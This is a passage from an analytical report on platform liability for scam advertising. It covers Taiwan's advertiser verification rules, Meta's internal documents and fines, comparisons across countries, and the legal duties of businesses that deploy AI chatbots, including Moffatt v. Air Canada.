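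Meta's staff estimated in an internal analysis, reported in the Carrier Management story, that rules making the company liable for its users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is more than nine times the fines Meta expected, although the story does not give the period the estimate covers. Meta's exposure would be large partly because so much fraud passes through its apps. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payments-related scam losses in 2023, more than double the share of all other social platforms combined.

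The EU is about to adopt a limited form of liability for online platforms. Under the new Payment Services Regulation, banks refund certain customers and can then seek compensation from the platforms. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. A European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) gives 14 December as the date of the final vote. The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so it will probably not apply before late 2028.

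A platform owes nothing unless, among other conditions, the bank has refunded its customer under the regulation. The main new right to a refund covers people tricked by someone posing as their own bank through channels that appear to belong to it. It doesn't cover people who pay a fake investment adviser, as many victims of scam ads do. They may still get a refund if the bank failed to monitor transactions for fraud as the regulation requires.

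Next, the platform must have lost the hosting exemption and be liable for the content. Linklaters describes the typical case as a platform failing to remove fraudulent content after being told about it. The compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in April refers to the exemption "as interpreted by the Court of Justice". After the Coyote ruling, a bank could therefore argue that a platform lost its protection by ranking the ad, even if nobody had reported it. But the text leaves banks' claims against platforms to national law, so the bank would still need a legal basis in its own country.

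Finally, the content must have led to the payment. The bank can prove this more easily than the victim can, because it has the payment records and can combine many cases. But it will often not know which ad the customer saw.

Under the EU rules, the platform in the earlier example would probably owe Ann and Ben's banks nothing for the £10,000 lost to a fake fund, provided the banks had monitored the payments properly. Meta's $9.3 billion estimate was for rules that made it liable for its users' scam losses, and the EU has agreed much narrower rules. Refunds may also make people less careful with their money. The regulation therefore lets a bank refuse to refund a grossly negligent customer, but the bank must justify the refusal.

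### What economic models predict

In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier use a richer model than the threshold rule to study when a platform should pay for harm done by the firms that use it. If those firms can pay for the harm themselves, making them liable keeps the harmful ones away, and platform liability is unnecessary. If they can't be made to pay, platform liability leads the platform to raise its price, which deters harmful firms, and to spend more on finding and removing them. Even then, the best level of platform liability may be less than the full harm.

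Scam advertisers fit the second case, since many hide behind shell companies or stolen accounts. But the prediction about prices is less reassuring for scams than for harmful firms in general, because fraudsters often have higher margins than their honest competitors. The effect on entry is also likely to be uneven, because a $20 identity check matters little to a company that spends $50,000 on ads but adds 40% to the cost of a $50 trial.

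In *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*, Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021) use a theoretical model to show that a platform funded by subscriptions always gains from better moderation technology, while one funded by advertising doesn't necessarily gain. The model concerns user posts, not liability, but it suggests that ad-funded platforms may underinvest in detection unless something outside the market, such as a penalty, makes accuracy worth more to them.

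Another proposal, *Audited Auctions* (Parker, Maayan and colleagues, 2026), puts the penalty on the advertiser. The platform audits some bidders at random and charges them according to the harm their ads do to others. If it audits one bidder in 50 and wants the expected penalty to be $200, it charges each harmful bidder it audits $10,000. The penalty depends on whether an advertiser takes part and how much harm its ad does, not on its bid, so advertisers who stay in the auction still have a reason to bid what the ad is worth to them. Advertisers whose ads do enough harm drop out.

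This approach has an advantage over Meta's penalty bids because advertisers pay only after an audit has found harm, rather than when software predicts that fraud is likely. If the audits are accurate, honest advertisers face little risk of being charged. Using data from X, Parker and colleagues estimate a social welfare gain of $1 million to $10 million a month from political ads on one large platform, but they call the figure illustrative and too rough for a forecast.

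The proposal works less well against fraud. A fraudster who has used a stolen identity will be gone by the time the bill for $10,000 arrives. Advertisers could have to pay a deposit first, as in some related schemes in which speakers stake money on what they say, but this would be hard on small businesses. The design also depends on an auctioneer who wants to maximise everyone's welfare, and Parker and colleagues observe that platforms have repeatedly put engagement first. The government would probably still have to make the platform run the audits.

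### The cost to honest advertisers

Large penalties for users' content have already caused platforms to block far too much in response to a sex trafficking law. In 2018 the US Congress passed FOSTA, which removed Section 230 protection for some claims and prosecutions over sex trafficking and the promotion of prostitution. Within days of the Senate's vote, the classified ads site Craigslist closed its entire US personals section, including listings from people who were just looking for a date.

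The threshold model explains why the section closed. The listings were free, so r was close to zero, while the possible penalties included prison sentences and lawsuits from victims. Even a very small chance of an unlawful listing was therefore enough to make closing the section worthwhile.

The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that prosecutors had brought only one case under FOSTA's new offence in about three years. It also found that parts of the online sex trade had moved to sites hosted abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence. A vague law with a severe maximum penalty can cause platforms to over-block even if it is rarely enforced, because they react to the penalty they fear. Later evidence on the market is hard to interpret because the FBI had shut down Backpage, the largest site for sex ads, under older laws a few days before FOSTA was signed.

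Unlike Craigslist's personals, scam ads earn the platform money. Meta would not close its advertising business over the fines it expected, but it might well turn away whole groups of customers, such as new advertisers. A Meta analysis from 2022 found that 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Not all of those were frauds, but a platform with a 50% threshold might refuse every new advertiser it had not checked, including the honest ones. Stone said Meta routinely disables such new accounts, some on the day they are created.

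Lawmakers can reduce this harm by penalising a platform only if it skipped a required check. A platform can then accept an unfamiliar advertiser who passes the checks, because it won't be penalised if the ad turns out to be a scam. Ofcom's draft code works roughly like this. Victims of the scams that still get through have to bear their losses or recover them elsewhere.

They can also make wrongful blocking expensive. If a platform had to pay an honest advertiser twice an ad's revenue for mistakenly blocking the ad, then with F at ten times revenue the threshold for blocking would rise from 10% to 25%. The appeals in the British draft cost a platform something when it blocks an ad by mistake, but less than damages would. Taiwan's protection for platforms that suspend accounts makes wrongful blocking less expensive.

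## What changed where advertiser checks became compulsory, and where they did not

Meta chose not to verify all its advertisers worldwide, but Taiwan's government made verification compulsory there, first through a narrow rule that it barely enforced and then through a broad one backed by the threat of a very large penalty. Meta's own staff measured the effect. Japan, Hong Kong and Britain relied at the time on Meta's voluntary measures. Comparing these places provides the best available evidence on whether compulsory checks work, although every comparison is imperfect.

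### Taiwan's rule for financial ads

In the second half of 2023, Taiwan's police asked social networks to remove about 50,000 scam ads, more than 90% of which were on Facebook, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The ads used fake images of business leaders, celebrities and politicians to promote investment schemes. That year, Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products.

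Regulators also told Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but its response over the following months did not satisfy them, according to the Reuters story in Carrier Management. The number of scam ads peaked after the law had passed. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud* (2026) reports that the government began scanning platforms for scam ads in December 2023 and detected 77,484 high-risk investment ads in the worst week of 2024. Because the scanning started so late, nobody knows whether there would have been even more ads without the rule.

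### A fine for each ad

Regulators lost patience in 2024, and a law passed that July required large platforms to verify all their advertisers, with the threatened fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, so they thought leaving would be cheaper than disobeying.

Meta's own figures show why. Before the new rules, about 18% of its advertising revenue in Taiwan, or $342 million a year, came from ads that broke at least one of its rules against false advertising or banned products. Its total ad revenue there was therefore about $1.9 billion a year. Police had found some 46,000 scam ads on Facebook in six months of 2023. Fines of $180,000 each for only a quarter of those would have exceeded Meta's annual ad revenue in Taiwan.

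Meta complied, rushing to verify advertisers before the deadlines. According to its internal documents, it could introduce universal verification in any country in less than six weeks, so technical difficulty probably explains little of its slow response to the 2023 rule. In his account on the Pulitzer Prizes site, Horwitz writes that when he placed his test ads in November 2025, Meta's system let him choose the United States, Britain, the European Union, India and Brazil, but not Taiwan or Singapore.

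### The fines Taiwan imposed

The penalties that Taiwan went on to impose were much smaller than the one it had threatened.

| Date | Fine | Reason | Fine per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (threat) | None imposed | Each unverified scam ad | $180,000 |
| May 2025 | NT$1 million ($33,000) | 2 ads that did not name who commissioned and funded them | About $17,000 |
| June 2025 | NT$15 million ($502,000) | 23 ads with the same fault | About $22,000 |
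| August 2025 | NT$2.5 million ($82,000) | 77 ads removed too late | About $1,100 |
| August 2026 | Two fines of NT$5 million | One over disclosing AI-generated images of people, one over handling scam ads | Not known |

*MODA fines Meta NT$1 million for ad disclosure violation under anti-fraud act* (Focus Taiwan, 2025) reported the first of these fines, the Taipei Times reported the June fine, and *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*, from the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, reported the latest two. The 2025 fines total NT$18.5 million, which matches the figure of about $590,000 that the ministry gave Reuters.

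Fines stayed low mainly because the law let platforms avoid them by removing ads promptly after notice. In May 2025 the then digital minister, Huang Yen-nun, told legislators that Meta had removed the other ads in the case within 24 hours of hearing about them, so regulators had no grounds to penalise it for those ads, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Meta could therefore run a scam ad for days without being fined, provided the ad carried the required information and Meta removed it promptly once the authorities noticed it. Taiwan News reported that Facebook removed more than 38,000 scam ads in the first quarter of 2025, and that police complained of an "endless loop" in which Meta acted only after they alerted it.

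The August 2025 fine shows that compliance was incomplete. The Taipei Times reported that Taipei's city government had notified Meta of 1,763 violations on Facebook in about a month. Meta missed the 24-hour deadline for 77 of them, partly because the city sent its notices on paper. The other 1,686 involved missing information about advertisers, more than six months after advertiser identity checks became compulsory. Meta later gave the information to the police.

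According to SETN's *詐騙2年狂撈1643億！藍營批Meta賺黑心錢 曝數發部每案「平均罰3.1萬」*, opposition legislators say the fines average only NT$31,000 (about $1,000) a case. They want clear rules for setting fines and more use of the legal maximum of NT$100 million. Meta replies that it deals with more than 99% of reported links within the 24 hours allowed. Both claims could be true. The $180,000 threat gave Meta a reason to build a verification system, which then cost little to keep running. The small fines since then give Meta little reason to look for scam ads before the authorities report them.

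### How far scam ads and losses fell

Several sets of figures describe what happened in Taiwan, and they differ enormously.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam ads just after verification, in Meta's tests (Taiwan and Singapore) | Not published | Not published | Up to 29% |
| Investment scam ads, ministry's figure for 2025 | Not published | Not published | 96% |
| Impersonation ads, ministry's figure for 2025 | Not published | Not published | 94% |
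| Investment scam ads detected per week | 77,484 (2024 peak) | About 388 (June 2026) | 99% |
| Impersonation ads detected per week | 38,139 (2024 peak) | About 670 (June 2026) | 98% |
| Monthly losses to fake investments | NT$8.9 billion (August 2024) | Under NT$2 billion (April 2026) | At least 77% |
| Monthly losses to all fraud | NT$13.1 billion (August 2024) | About NT$3.8 billion (July 2026) | 71% |
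| Monthly fraud cases | 19,590 (August 2024) | About 11,200 (July 2026) | 43% |

The figures for losses and cases come from the police. TVBS News, a Taiwanese broadcaster, reported the totals for August 2024. The later totals are calculated from the percentage falls to July 2026 given in King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026). The investment losses come from *Safeguarding Capital Market Resilience*, an article by Chang, a manager at the Taiwan Stock Exchange.

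Meta's figure is the smallest because it measures only the immediate effect of verification. The 29% drop was the largest that Meta's tests found.

The ministry's percentages cover every measure the government took, and they probably overstate the fall in fraud. The weekly figures start from the worst week of 2024, which would make almost any later week look good. They also count only the fraud that the ministry's software recognises. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs explained that platforms turn the fraud patterns it reports into training data and detection rules. The platforms therefore learn to block the kinds of ads the ministry already knows about, and a fraudster who invents a new pattern may escape both the ministry's software and the platforms' systems. A count from a random sample of all ads, checked by people, would be more convincing.

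The police figures record money that people lost, which is closer to what matters, but they include scams that never involved an ad. Reported losses also depend on a few very large cases and on whether victims come forward. The police launched their fraud dashboard in August 2024, just after the new law took effect, so it doesn't show the trend before the law.

Investment scam ads detected by the ministry fell by 99%, but losses to investment scams fell by roughly 80%. Some fraudsters may have found victims by other routes, and some ads may have escaped the scanner. Even so, measurement problems are unlikely to explain all of the drop in losses from nearly NT$9 billion a month to under NT$2 billion. Some published claims are much less reliable. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, puts the fall in online scam losses at nearly $700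 million a month, which is more than the roughly $437 million police recorded for all fraud in August 2024.

### How much of the fall came from verification

Taiwan introduced several anti-fraud measures at about the same time, and any of them could have reduced losses. The ministry was already scanning ads before the new law, which added the 24-hour deadline for takedowns. A public reporting portal opened on 30 September 2024. By July 2026 it had received about 1.1 million reports, of which the authorities had confirmed 542,082 as fraudulent, and platforms were receiving more than 20,000 removal notices a month. Banks introduced early-warning systems for suspicious accounts, telecoms companies connected their systems to a police database, and the stock exchange ran an anti-scam campaign.

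One way to separate these effects is to compare scams that depend heavily on ads with scams that don't. TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025) reported that investment fraud had fallen from an average of 186 cases a day to 90 since December 2024, while other fraud fell from 314 to 250. The identity duty began in January 2025, between the two measurements. Investment scams often start with an ad, so if controls on ads were working, one would expect investment fraud to fall more than other fraud. It fell by about half, and other fraud by about a fifth. But the comparison can't separate the effect of verification from that of scanning and takedowns, which also target ads. The period also includes the Lunar New Year holiday, when fraud may fall anyway.

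Meta's own analysis suggests that verification can prevent only some problematic advertising. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers produced twice as much of it as those who had submitted their details. If that refers to total volume, verified advertisers produced a third of it, so blocking everyone else could have removed at most two thirds. Something besides identity checks must then explain much of a fall of 96% or 99%.

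Meta's removal figures support the same conclusion. Meta says it removed 10.9 million scam ads in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, more than 3.1 million of them in 2026. The monthly average rose from about 350,000 before 2026 to about 480,000 in 2026. Better detection could explain some of the rise, but fraudsters are clearly still trying to advertise, and Meta still has to catch them after they get past the identity check or try to avoid it.

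Giving verification 29% of the credit and other measures the rest would still be wrong, because verification also makes bans harder to evade. This benefit grows as the platform bans more people, so a test run immediately after the change would mostly miss it. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that compulsory verification had a moderate effect on its own, and that the much larger fall also required scanning, fast removal and probably action by the banks.

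Outsiders can't easily check this. According to Kieran Maynard's *Taiwan Anti-Fraud Act Data*, the annual reports required by the law were available from Google, LINE and TikTok by July 2026, but Meta's was not yet retrievable. The three available reports cover different periods, so their figures aren't comparable.

### Where the blocked ads went

Meta lets an advertiser choose several countries for one campaign. If a fraudster with $1,000 to spend in Taiwan, Japan and Malaysia refuses to prove his identity, Meta stops showing his ads in Taiwan, but its system can still spend the $1,000 in the other two countries, where people then see the ads more often.

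Scam ads fell in Taiwan after the rule change, but Meta's experiments showed that its algorithms were sending them to users in other markets. According to a document from March 2025, the revenue had been "rerouted to the remaining target countries" and the harm would move too. Meta recovered much of the revenue it would otherwise have lost. Staff concluded that unless verification was "enforced globally", Meta would be relocating scams more than fighting them.

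The 29% reduction is therefore local, and the worldwide reduction must have been smaller. Displacement also makes comparisons between countries misleading. If some of the scam ads that disappear from Taiwan move to Japan, the gap between the two countries grows by more than the number of scam ads prevented.

Displacement is unlikely to be complete. An ad in which a Taiwanese television host recommends a stock would persuade few people in Brazil, and Meta's documents describe much, but not all, of the revenue as recovered. Rerouting is also partly Meta's choice, because it could refuse an advertiser's whole campaign if the advertiser fails verification in one of the campaign's target countries. Briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg warned that regulators in the countries receiving the extra scams would probably crack down as well. Reuters couldn't establish whether he read them.

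Fraudsters can also switch formats within the same country. In Taiwan, cases involving online posts and fake one-page shops had risen by 56% and losses from them by 733%, according to police figures from August 2026. Criminals used posts on Threads, Meta's text-based social network, to offer cheap farm produce and fan merchandise. Meta says it has suspended more than 7,900 Threads users since June. According to the National Immigration Agency's *Online Shopping Scams Rise Again*, scammers then move the conversation to private messages to avoid the platform's monitoring. In GASA's (2026) survey of how scammers reach people in Taiwan, 41% of respondents named social media, 37% instant messaging and 23% digital ads.

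The advertiser checks don't cover unpaid posts, which scammers have shifted towards. But total losses, including those from shopping scams, were still 71% lower in July 2026 than in August 2024, so this shift has offset only part of the drop. Fake shops also tend to take less from each victim than fake investment funds do.

The interior ministry still linked Meta's platforms to 14,073 fraud cases between January and April 2026, or 84% of the total. That implies a total of about 16,700 cases, far fewer than police handle in four months, so the percentage probably covers only cases in which they identified an online platform.

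### Singapore

Singapore also requires advertisers to verify their identity, and Meta included the country in its tests. Scam cases there fell by 27.6% in 2025 to 37,308, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*, and losses fell from S$1.1 billion to S$913.1 million. But the median loss per case rose from S$1,389 to S$1,644, according to the force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026).

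These totals are weak evidence of verification's effect. One type of scam that fell notably was the "fake friend" call, in which a scammer phones and pretends to be someone the victim knows. Advertiser checks could not have affected these calls. In September 2025, Singapore also ordered Meta to act against impersonation of officials.

Another limit of advertiser checks is that they won't get a scam ad removed if the platform's rules allow it, although knowing who placed the ad helps the police afterwards. In autumn 2024, Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at local users, and Meta's staff found that only 23% of them broke the company's rules. The rest included offers of 80% off designer fashion, fake concert tickets and job ads that falsely claimed to come from large technology companies.

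### Japan and Hong Kong

Japan considered compulsory verification in 2024, when its regulators were angry about fake investments and AI-made celebrity endorsements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta knew that the regulators judged its performance by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Within a few months, they found fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none on its last four days. Fumiaki Kobayashi, a prominent legislator, told a local news outlet that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. Japan did not make verification compulsory.

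Stone, Meta's spokesman, says that deleting an ad from the library also deletes it from the platform, so fewer scam ads in the library means fewer scam ads overall. The deletions did protect some people. But staff wrote that they wanted to make bad content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Once Meta began deleting the scam ads that popular searches returned, those searches were no longer a reasonable sample of its ads. An ad for a fake fund that used none of the popular search terms would have stayed up, while the search results looked clean.

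Meta later used the same method in other markets, including the United States, Europe, India, Australia and Brazil. This weakens any comparison between countries that relies on searches of the Ad Library, because a low count may reflect Meta's attention to the search terms rather than fewer scam ads. Taiwan's ministry runs its own scanner, which is harder to anticipate than a list of popular searches, but its results could be skewed in the same way if Meta learned what it looks for.

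Hong Kong's financial regulators considered rules that would have forced platforms to verify financial advertisers. Meta's staff helped them write a voluntary "anti-scam charter" instead, and coordinated with Google, which also signed it. In July 2025 a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the final wording "does not introduce new commitments or require additional product development". A Google spokesperson said the company had signed voluntarily because the charter would benefit customers. The regulators say they have no power to require verification. A charter that requires nothing new of Meta can't be expected to reduce scam ads, and nobody has published figures suggesting that it did.

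Countries without a mandate make poor comparison groups because Meta has an internal "playbook" for introducing some checks before regulation. Under the playbook, Meta should offer a voluntary verification scheme about a year before it expects regulation and ask for time to let it work. Six months later, it should require verification from "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still makes checks compulsory for everyone, Meta should ask for an extension. Stone denies that Meta tries to stall or weaken regulation. If Meta follows the playbook, a country considering a law will already have some checks, so comparing it with a country that has a law will understate the law's effect.

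### The same ad in Britain and Australia

LexisNexis' *Meta vowed to stop illegal financial ads in Britain* describes a more direct test by Reuters. A reporter created a Facebook investment ad promising 10% a week and tried to run it in Britain and Australia. When Meta asked whether the ad was for financial services, the reporter left the box unticked, as a scammer would. The ad went live in Britain without further checks, and Reuters soon withdrew it. In Australia, Meta blocked it and asked for proof that the financial regulator had authorised Reuters to advertise financial services.

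At that time Meta risked no financial penalty for scam ads in Britain, while in Australia it could be fined up to A$50 million under what Reuters calls a mandatory approach to verifying financial advertisers. Meta says improvements to its process in Australia caught the ad, but it did not say what they were.

An important strength of the test is that the ad, the platform and the reporter's behaviour were the same in both countries. It shows that Meta can recognise an undeclared financial ad and had this ability switched on in Australia but not in Britain. One ad might get through or fail by luck, so the test doesn't show how often either system works. Nor does it separate the effect of the penalty's size from that of the kind of duty. Most duties under Australia's Scams Prevention Framework don't start until March 2027, so Meta may also have been preparing for rules that weren't yet in force.

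Meta promised in 2022 to accept financial ads in Britain only from authorised firms. But in one week of November 2025, an FCA review found 1,052 ads on Meta's platforms for currency trading and contracts for difference, a risky way of betting on prices, from advertisers the FCA had not authorised. The FCA had already reported the advertisers behind 56% of these ads to Meta. When it repeated the review in December, it again found that a few repeat offenders were responsible for most of the illegal ads. Meta says it acts on the vast majority of reports within days.

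These 1,052 ads are not directly comparable with the 388 a week that Taiwan's scanner now finds. The FCA looked at two financial products on one company's apps and counted any ad from an unauthorised firm, whether or not it was a scam. Taiwan's scanner covers several platforms and counts ads that it flags as high-risk. The British figures are more useful as evidence that Meta's promise did not keep out advertisers the regulator had already named.

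### China's brief crackdown

Meta's treatment of Chinese advertisers is a clear example of what enforcement can do without a law. In 2024 Meta earned more than $18 billion from advertisers in China, and its staff calculated that about 19% of that came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. After Meta set up a special team, the share fell to 9% by the end of the year.

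Then, according to an internal document, the team was "asked to pause" following an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and lifted its freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, reports that Meta also reinstated 4,000 smaller agencies, which brought in $240 million a year, roughly half of it from ads that broke Meta's rules. By mid-2025 the banned share was back up to about 16%.

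Stone says that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure but told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. He also says Meta again stopped approving new Chinese agencies in late 2024 because of their misconduct. But in February 2025, managers wrote that they no longer aimed to bring Chinese ads up to the standard of the rest of the world and would only "maintain the % of global harm" from China.

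The share of banned ads fell when Meta made the effort and rose when it stopped, within the same company and market, which is stronger evidence of cause than a single before-and-after comparison. Some of the rise may have come from the readmitted agencies rather than the loss of the team, but Meta made both decisions. At 2024 revenue, the drop from 19% to 9% was worth about $1.8 billion a year, which is a plausible reason for Meta to have stopped.

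The episode also weakens the claim that fraudsters always find a way round controls. The share of banned advertising fell by ten percentage points in about six months, without any new law. A legal duty would have prevented Meta from ending the work whenever its priorities changed.

### Voluntary verification at Google and Meta

Google announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and in 2025 it said it had verified more than 90% of them. In April 2025, an internal Meta review of forums where fraudsters discuss their methods concluded that "it is easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google". Meta's consultants at Propellerfish found that Google required thorough identity checks and that TikTok was also stricter than Meta.

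This is some evidence for verification, but the Meta review gives no reasons for its conclusion. Google also differs in other ways. People using a search engine are often looking for something specific, so it is harder to reach them with an unexpected celebrity endorsement than on Facebook. Verification hasn't stopped fraudsters from trying Google, since the company blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads worldwide in 2025 and suspended 24.9 million accounts for breaking its rules.

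Meta has verified political advertisers since 2018, after Russian buyers posed as Americans during the 2016 election. Rob Leathern, who oversaw that work, expected the company to extend it to all advertisers. In late 2024 Meta's staff planned to announce that the company would verify every advertiser, partly so that it could set its own definition of verification and its own timetable. They postponed the announcement and then cancelled it because, according to one document, the leadership had changed its mind. Managers also worried that checking every advertiser would make it harder to sell Meta's paid verification badges, which cost businesses up to $349.99 a month.

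EMARKETER's *Meta expands advertiser verification amid scam concerns* describes a narrower pledge that Meta made in 2026. Meta pledged that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% in 2025 and 55% at the end of 2024. It says the other 10% will come from low-risk businesses such as small family firms.

Meta's 90% target isn't comparable to Google's 90%, because Meta counts revenue and Google counts advertisers. A few large companies provide much of an ad platform's income and are easy to verify, so Meta could reach 90% of revenue while leaving many small accounts unchecked. The remaining 10% is also about the share of 2024 revenue that Meta once expected from scams and banned goods, an estimate it now calls too high. Whether the pledge reduces fraud will depend on how well Meta identifies low-risk advertisers. CNA's *EU says Meta failing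 to protect Facebook, Instagram users from scam ads* (2026) reported that on 3 December 2026, four weeks before Meta's deadline, the European Commission said its investigation had found "millions" of deceptive ads on Facebook and Instagram.

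## What the law already asks of AI deployers

Taiwan could threaten Meta with a fine for each unverified ad because its law specified what an ad seller must check. A business that offers its customers a generative chatbot faces few rules that specific. The EU has written detailed duties for some deployers, though most do not apply yet, and several US states have passed narrower laws. Otherwise, courts and regulators apply general law on negligence, contracts and misleading trade practices.

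### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for private purposes. Article 26 sets out most of a deployer's duties, but it covers only "high-risk" systems. These are systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, and systems used for listed purposes, including hiring, marking exams, scoring credit and deciding who gets public benefits.

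Under the EU AI Act, a bank that scores loan applicants with a high-risk system will have to follow the developer's instructions and put trained staff in charge who have the authority to overrule the system. It must check that the data it feeds in is relevant, monitor how the system performs, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the system endangers people's safety or rights, it must stop using it and tell the developer and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case. Before first use, the bank must assess how the system could affect fundamental rights, which is the closest the Act comes to making a deployer check for harm in advance.

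These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The delay does not affect an airline whose chatbot answers questions about refunds, because customer service is not on the list. But a deployer can bring itself under the high-risk rules. If a bank uses a general-purpose chatbot to decide who gets a loan, Article 25 treats the bank as the provider of a high-risk system, with the heavier duties of a developer.

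Article 50, on disclosure, has applied since 2 August 2026 and reaches many more businesses. Deployers must label deepfakes, and must label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine. But under the Act, a business also counts as a provider if it has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. An airline that builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model and brands it as its own is therefore arguably the provider of the chatbot, while OpenAI remains the provider of the model.

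Disclosure does not make a chatbot's answers more accurate. A chatbot can announce that it is an AI, give a passenger the wrong refund rule, and still comply fully with Article 50 of the EU AI Act. The Act also bans purposefully deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, but that ban fits a fraudster's chatbot much better than an airline's mistake.

A deployer that breaches Article 26 or 50 of the EU AI Act risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small firms. The Act gives people harmed by the breach no right to compensation.

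### Compensation for defective AI in Europe

The revised Product Liability Directive gives victims a claim. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Liability is strict, so the manufacturer of a defective product pays even if it was careful.

A victim can sue the company that made the AI system, the maker of a defective component such as the underlying model, and any company that presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on the product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative is liable too. A company that substantially modifies a product and supplies it to others is liable as a manufacturer. Distributors, and online marketplaces that appear to be the seller, are liable if they fail to name one of these companies within a month of being asked.

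Businesses that merely use an AI system are not on this list. A bank that runs a credit model internally does not supply a product to the applicant, but an airline that offers passengers a chatbot under its own brand may well count as the chatbot's manufacturer.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a passenger who overpaid for a ticket can't claim under it, and neither can someone whom a chatbot talked into a fake investment.

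Manufacturers may also argue that a wrong answer is bad information, which is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble still excludes the content of digital files such as e-books. No court has yet decided whether a chatbot's answer is content in that sense. It seems more natural to treat the answer as part of how the software works, since it doesn't exist until the software produces it.

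Victims will find it easier to prove their case. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the defendant refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have extended similar help to claims based on fault, including claims for financial loss where national law allows them. Courts could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to hand over evidence. If a claimant had shown that a deployer was at fault, for example by failing to monitor the system, and that the fault had probably affected the output, the court would have presumed the link between the two. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the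 loss.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who loses money to a careless deployer must rely on national law, which differs between member states. The proposal would have helped less with customer-service chatbots, because outside high-risk uses the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

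### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case of a deployer paying for its chatbot's mistake concerned a bereavement fare. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt looked for flights from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement rate by filling in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its words "bereavement fares" linked to a page where the airline said it did not give the discount after travel.

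An employee told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt paid C$794.98 to fly to Toronto and C$845.38 to fly back, then applied for the discount within the 90 days, but the airline refused. After Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt turned down.

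The case went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

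Rivers then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation. He found that Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, that the chatbot's answer was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Air Canada said the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. In February 2024 he awarded C$650.88 in damages, less than the C$880 Moffatt had asked for. Interest and fees raised the total to C$812.02.

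The Air Canada decision is weaker authority than its fame suggests. It binds no other court, the sum was small, and Air Canada offered little evidence. The airline did not explain how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the answer may well have come from a script rather than a generative model. The reasoning would apply equally to either. Liability also depended on a lack of reasonable care, so a deployer that could show careful testing might win a similar case.

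The regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a comparable result in the same month. A business information website had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets, because the website's software had matched the wrong records. The court held the operator directly responsible, although no employee had been involved in the error, because the operator had chosen to publish automatically.

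### American suits over chatbots

In the United States the leading cases concern defamation and injury, and nearly all the defendants built the models they ran.

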